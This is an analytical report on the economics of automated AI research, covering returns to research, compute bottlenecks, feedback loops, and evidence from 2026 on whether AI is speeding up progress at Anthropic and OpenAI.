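| r | β | Each doubling takes longer by, frozen input | Each doubling takes longer by, AI labour | Ten doublings, frozen input | Ten doublings, AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times | 1.41 times | about 1,500 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.54 times | 1.09 times | 173 | 16 |
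| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1 (no change) | 89 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 1.32 times | 0.93 times | 54 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.19 times | 0.84 times | 27 | 4.8 |

When r is above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. That time is 14 old doubling times if r is 1.25 and 5.8 if r is 2. No real technology can double infinitely many times, so the equation must fail at some point, but it could describe many doublings before then.

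How much the doubling time changes from one doubling to the next depends on λ as well as r. With r at 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if λ is 1, but only 3% less if λ is 0.25. An explosion with a low λ could look like ordinary exponential growth for a long time.

### Feedback too weak for an explosion

People still do much of the research, and experiments need computers, so doubling A raises research input by less than a factor of two. Let e be the percentage rise in research input from a 1% rise in A. In the extreme case, research input rises in proportion to A and e is 1. For any constant e, progress accelerates without outside help only if r · e is above 1.

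Weaker feedback still speeds up growth. If staff and compute add m a year to the growth rate of research input, research input grows at m + e · g_A. In balanced growth g_A is r times that, which gives:

g_A = r · m / (1 − r · e)

When r is 1, long-run growth is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI labour if e is 1/3, and twice as fast if e is 1/2.

In the baseline, the time horizon doubles every seven months, and halving the growth of all inputs eventually lengthens the doubling time to 14 months. If AI labour with an e of a third joins the research at the same time, the doubling time settles at about 11 months instead, or a little over nine with an e of a half. The AI labour reduces the slowdown only if it is new. If it had been contributing at the same strength all along, the seven months would already include its effect, and the doubling time would still rise to 14.

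If staff and compute stop growing altogether, m is zero. Growth then fades towards zero unless r · e is at least 1.

### Compute as a bottleneck

An AI researcher still needs computers to test ideas. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of 0.67 in OpenAI's research input, which leaves a third for labour. If better algorithms multiply only the labour, e is a third and r would have to exceed 3 for an explosion. The effective return, r · e, falls from 1.89 to about 0.6 for their language-model estimate and from 0.96 to about 0.3 for the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs. Only values of r near 3.21, the top of the interval for language models, would still give an effective return above 1.

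This correction assumes that labour keeps its weight of a third however many AI researchers a company runs. That is true only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how easily a company can replace compute with labour, or the reverse. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully, and e rises towards 1 as their number grows.

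If σ is below 1, compute matters more as the number of AI researchers grows, and research input has a ceiling. If compute's initial weight is 0.67, unlimited AI labour could raise research input only 1.5-fold when σ is 0.5, and about fivefold when σ is 0.8. Once research input nears that ceiling, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also produce an explosion.

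One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the way AI companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company that can easily substitute one for the other will respond by buying much more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, the study found a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that researchers can easily replace compute.

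A second calculation measured compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best model. This may be the measure that matters, because each realistic test needs more compute as models get larger. It gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

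We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it to a third of each company's training compute in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year.

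The second version also assumes that AI systems are no better than people at learning from small experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a closely related skill with *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the advantage carried over to a real laboratory, it would be worth as much as having 2.3 times the experimental compute. Better AI would then raise the value of compute as well as the supply of labour, and e could be well above a third. Eight tasks can't show whether the advantage holds for experiments near the scale of a frontier model.

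Fixed training compute could also weaken the feedback. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency appears only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula for capability, C, where T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but capability would stay at T² until the company trained a larger model. There is still some reason for optimism about progress at fixed compute. Companies may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. AI systems that had to work with a fixed budget might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

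### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Jones's equation sets no upper limit on how much parallel research can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, a thousand times as many AI researchers make progress 32 times as fast, however long each experiment takes to run. The equation also adds all research into one quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

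Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks that all contribute to progress and cannot easily replace each other. If AI could do half of the tasks and had unlimited compute for them, research capacity could rise only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Economists have used the same mechanics to study automation in the whole economy, including Jones in a 2026 paper with Christopher Tonetti subtitled "How weak links tame the growth explosion".

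AI progress feeds back into this kind of research through efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1.

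To estimate the efficiency return, which corresponds to r, Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth to get 0.92 a year. The main estimate tracks the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test. Dividing 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 a year gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time people take on 96 of METR's tasks to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed a person. The calculation counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that came from better algorithms, since compute is fixed in this scenario. The capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

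Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli notes, it is not the probability of an explosion.

The efficiency return is so close to 1 that ordinary choices about the data can move it above or below 1. If research input includes experimental compute and grows at 1.15 a year, the return drops to 0.8. If efficiency growth is instead 1.17 a year, as the estimate based on running costs implies, the return rises to 1.36. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot capture the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. It may err in the other direction too, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only an efficiency gain.

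Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model suggests that capability is the tighter constraint. AI labour is abundant in this model, but it can pick only the apples below a certain height. Those apples soon run out, and adding more labour of the same quality then yields almost nothing.

METR tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Contributors said human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem. Still, if research generally works this way, λ is close to zero for extra copies of the same model, and only a more capable model restarts progress. Efficiency gains that just let a company run more copies would then do little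 for the feedback.

AI may also be much better at improving some algorithms than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Routines close to their physical limits also have little room to improve, since one that runs at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

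### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop, in which better algorithms lead to better models and better models lead to more research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses benchmark scores to place models on a common scale. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI, so one more point requires about 15% more. With compute fixed and r at 1, that takes about 15% more research input. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point of capability raises research input by at least 15%. By their estimate, Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had made its research 15% more productive.

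Their estimate of the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would give only 2% to 4% a point.

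However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the average over those points would be about 19%, above the threshold. They acknowledge that the effect has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2, as Ho's best guess for algorithmic efficiency implies, the loop needs about 8% per point, so 9% would be enough. If r is 0.5, it needs about 36%. Uncertainty about r therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about how useful AI is to researchers.

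The calculation leaves out the feedback loop through revenue, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which makes AI more capable. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors, develops a general condition for growth to accelerate when several feedback loops operate at once. Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI. The condition uses a table of the effect of a 1% rise in each stock, such as algorithms or chips, on the amount added to every other stock. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that combines all the direct and indirect effects, is above 1.

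Suppose a 1% rise in either of two stocks, such as software and compute, raises its own additions by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Neither stock can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but the two can together, because the dominant eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A forecast that treats compute as an outside input therefore understates the feedback if AI revenue pays for the chips. This feedback is slower than feedback through software, because chips and data centres take time to build.

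Faster algorithmic progress need not speed up AI progress on every kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine AI's value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities need to improve for AI to keep improving its own algorithms. The time horizon on checkable technical tasks could therefore double ever faster while progress on work that is harder to measure continued at its old pace.

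### The faster progress of 2026

Two sets of data from late 2026 show progress speeding up inside the companies where AI already does much of the coding. The first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR produced after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. Its main finding, as reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the period of the earlier pace as March 2024 to October 2025.

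METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), an ongoing thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speedup in which their models began to improve about twice as fast, OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

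Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The second set of data, on pretraining, comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports OpenAI's own measurements of how well its models predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code.

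*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is more striking because standard scaling laws predict that the loss falls more slowly as models improve.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, so reasoning models can't directly explain OpenAI's curve. A comment by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI labour. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models successfully. When it solved the problem in early 2026, its models benefited from two years of ordinary research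 at once, and the company could also use the computing power it had added in the meantime. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, which any other explanation has to improve on.

Pachocki expects AI could bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If he is right, most of AI's effect on pretraining loss may still be to come.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in November 2026 in response to this kind of evidence. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at almost everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company, so that estimate's uncertainty largely carries over to the forecast.

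Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less confident. He sees the evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. METR's finding counts against the view that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster, but it does not test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, as it would in the example with σ at 0.8.

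### Faster inputs, AI labour or easier ideas

In Jones's equation, research can speed up because inputs grow faster, AI adds labour, or ideas become easier to find (a higher φ). Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster, but the published evidence does not show whether its hiring or experimental compute did.

METR favours AI labour as the explanation for the speed-up, and the equation gives a rough estimate of how much would be needed. If about half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, and that half did not speed up, algorithmic progress must have become about three times as fast for the total pace to double. At a given level of technology, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to I^λ, where I is research input, so research input would have to be three times its normal level if λ is 1, and nine times if λ is 0.5.

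With labour's weight at a third, tripling research input through labour alone takes 27 times as much labour, and raising it ninefold takes more than 700 times as much. The closest available measurement is from OpenAI, where agents supplied 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August 2026. Even if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be about four times human labour, which would raise research input only 1.6-fold.

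AI labour can therefore explain a doubling only if compute is a much weaker bottleneck than its share of spending suggests, or if AI also makes better use of the compute, as it did in *TasteVal*. Even if compute and labour were perfect substitutes, λ were 1 and AI agents were as good as people, a fourfold rise in labour would only double research input, because labour starts with a third of the weight. Tripling research input would take about seven times the labour, so each agent workday would have to be worth about two human workdays. These figures combine data from two companies and assume a fixed relationship between capability and effective compute, so they show only the direction of the problem.

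Davidson points out that if AI labour did not cause the speed-up, then either other inputs grew much faster or research now yields more than it used to. The higher yield could come from a higher φ, or from a new method, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, that raises θ, the constant in Jones's equation. A higher θ makes research more productive once but leaves the difficulty of further progress unchanged, so the growth rate would jump and then drift back. With λ at 0.5 and research input growing at 1.15 a year, a doubled rate of algorithmic progress would fall to about 19% above its original level after two years.

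OpenAI's record does not obviously fit that pattern. According to nostalgebraist, the company's models kept improving at roughly the new, faster rate after 2024. Either the data are too sparse and noisy to show the decline, or inputs grew fast enough to hide it, or φ is higher for reasoning models than for their predecessors. A higher φ is hard to establish from two years of data, for the same reason that λ and β are hard to separate in any smooth record.

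If gw is right, OpenAI's loss curve can be explained without a change in φ. The company's older models would have been worse than its level of technology allowed, because they did not yet use what its researchers had learned. The loss should then return to something near its old rate of decline once OpenAI has used up the backlog of unused findings and the spare compute. If AI labour is responsible instead and r · e is below 1, progress should settle at a faster pace, as long as staff and compute keep growing. Progress would keep accelerating after staff and compute stopped growing only if r · e is above 1.
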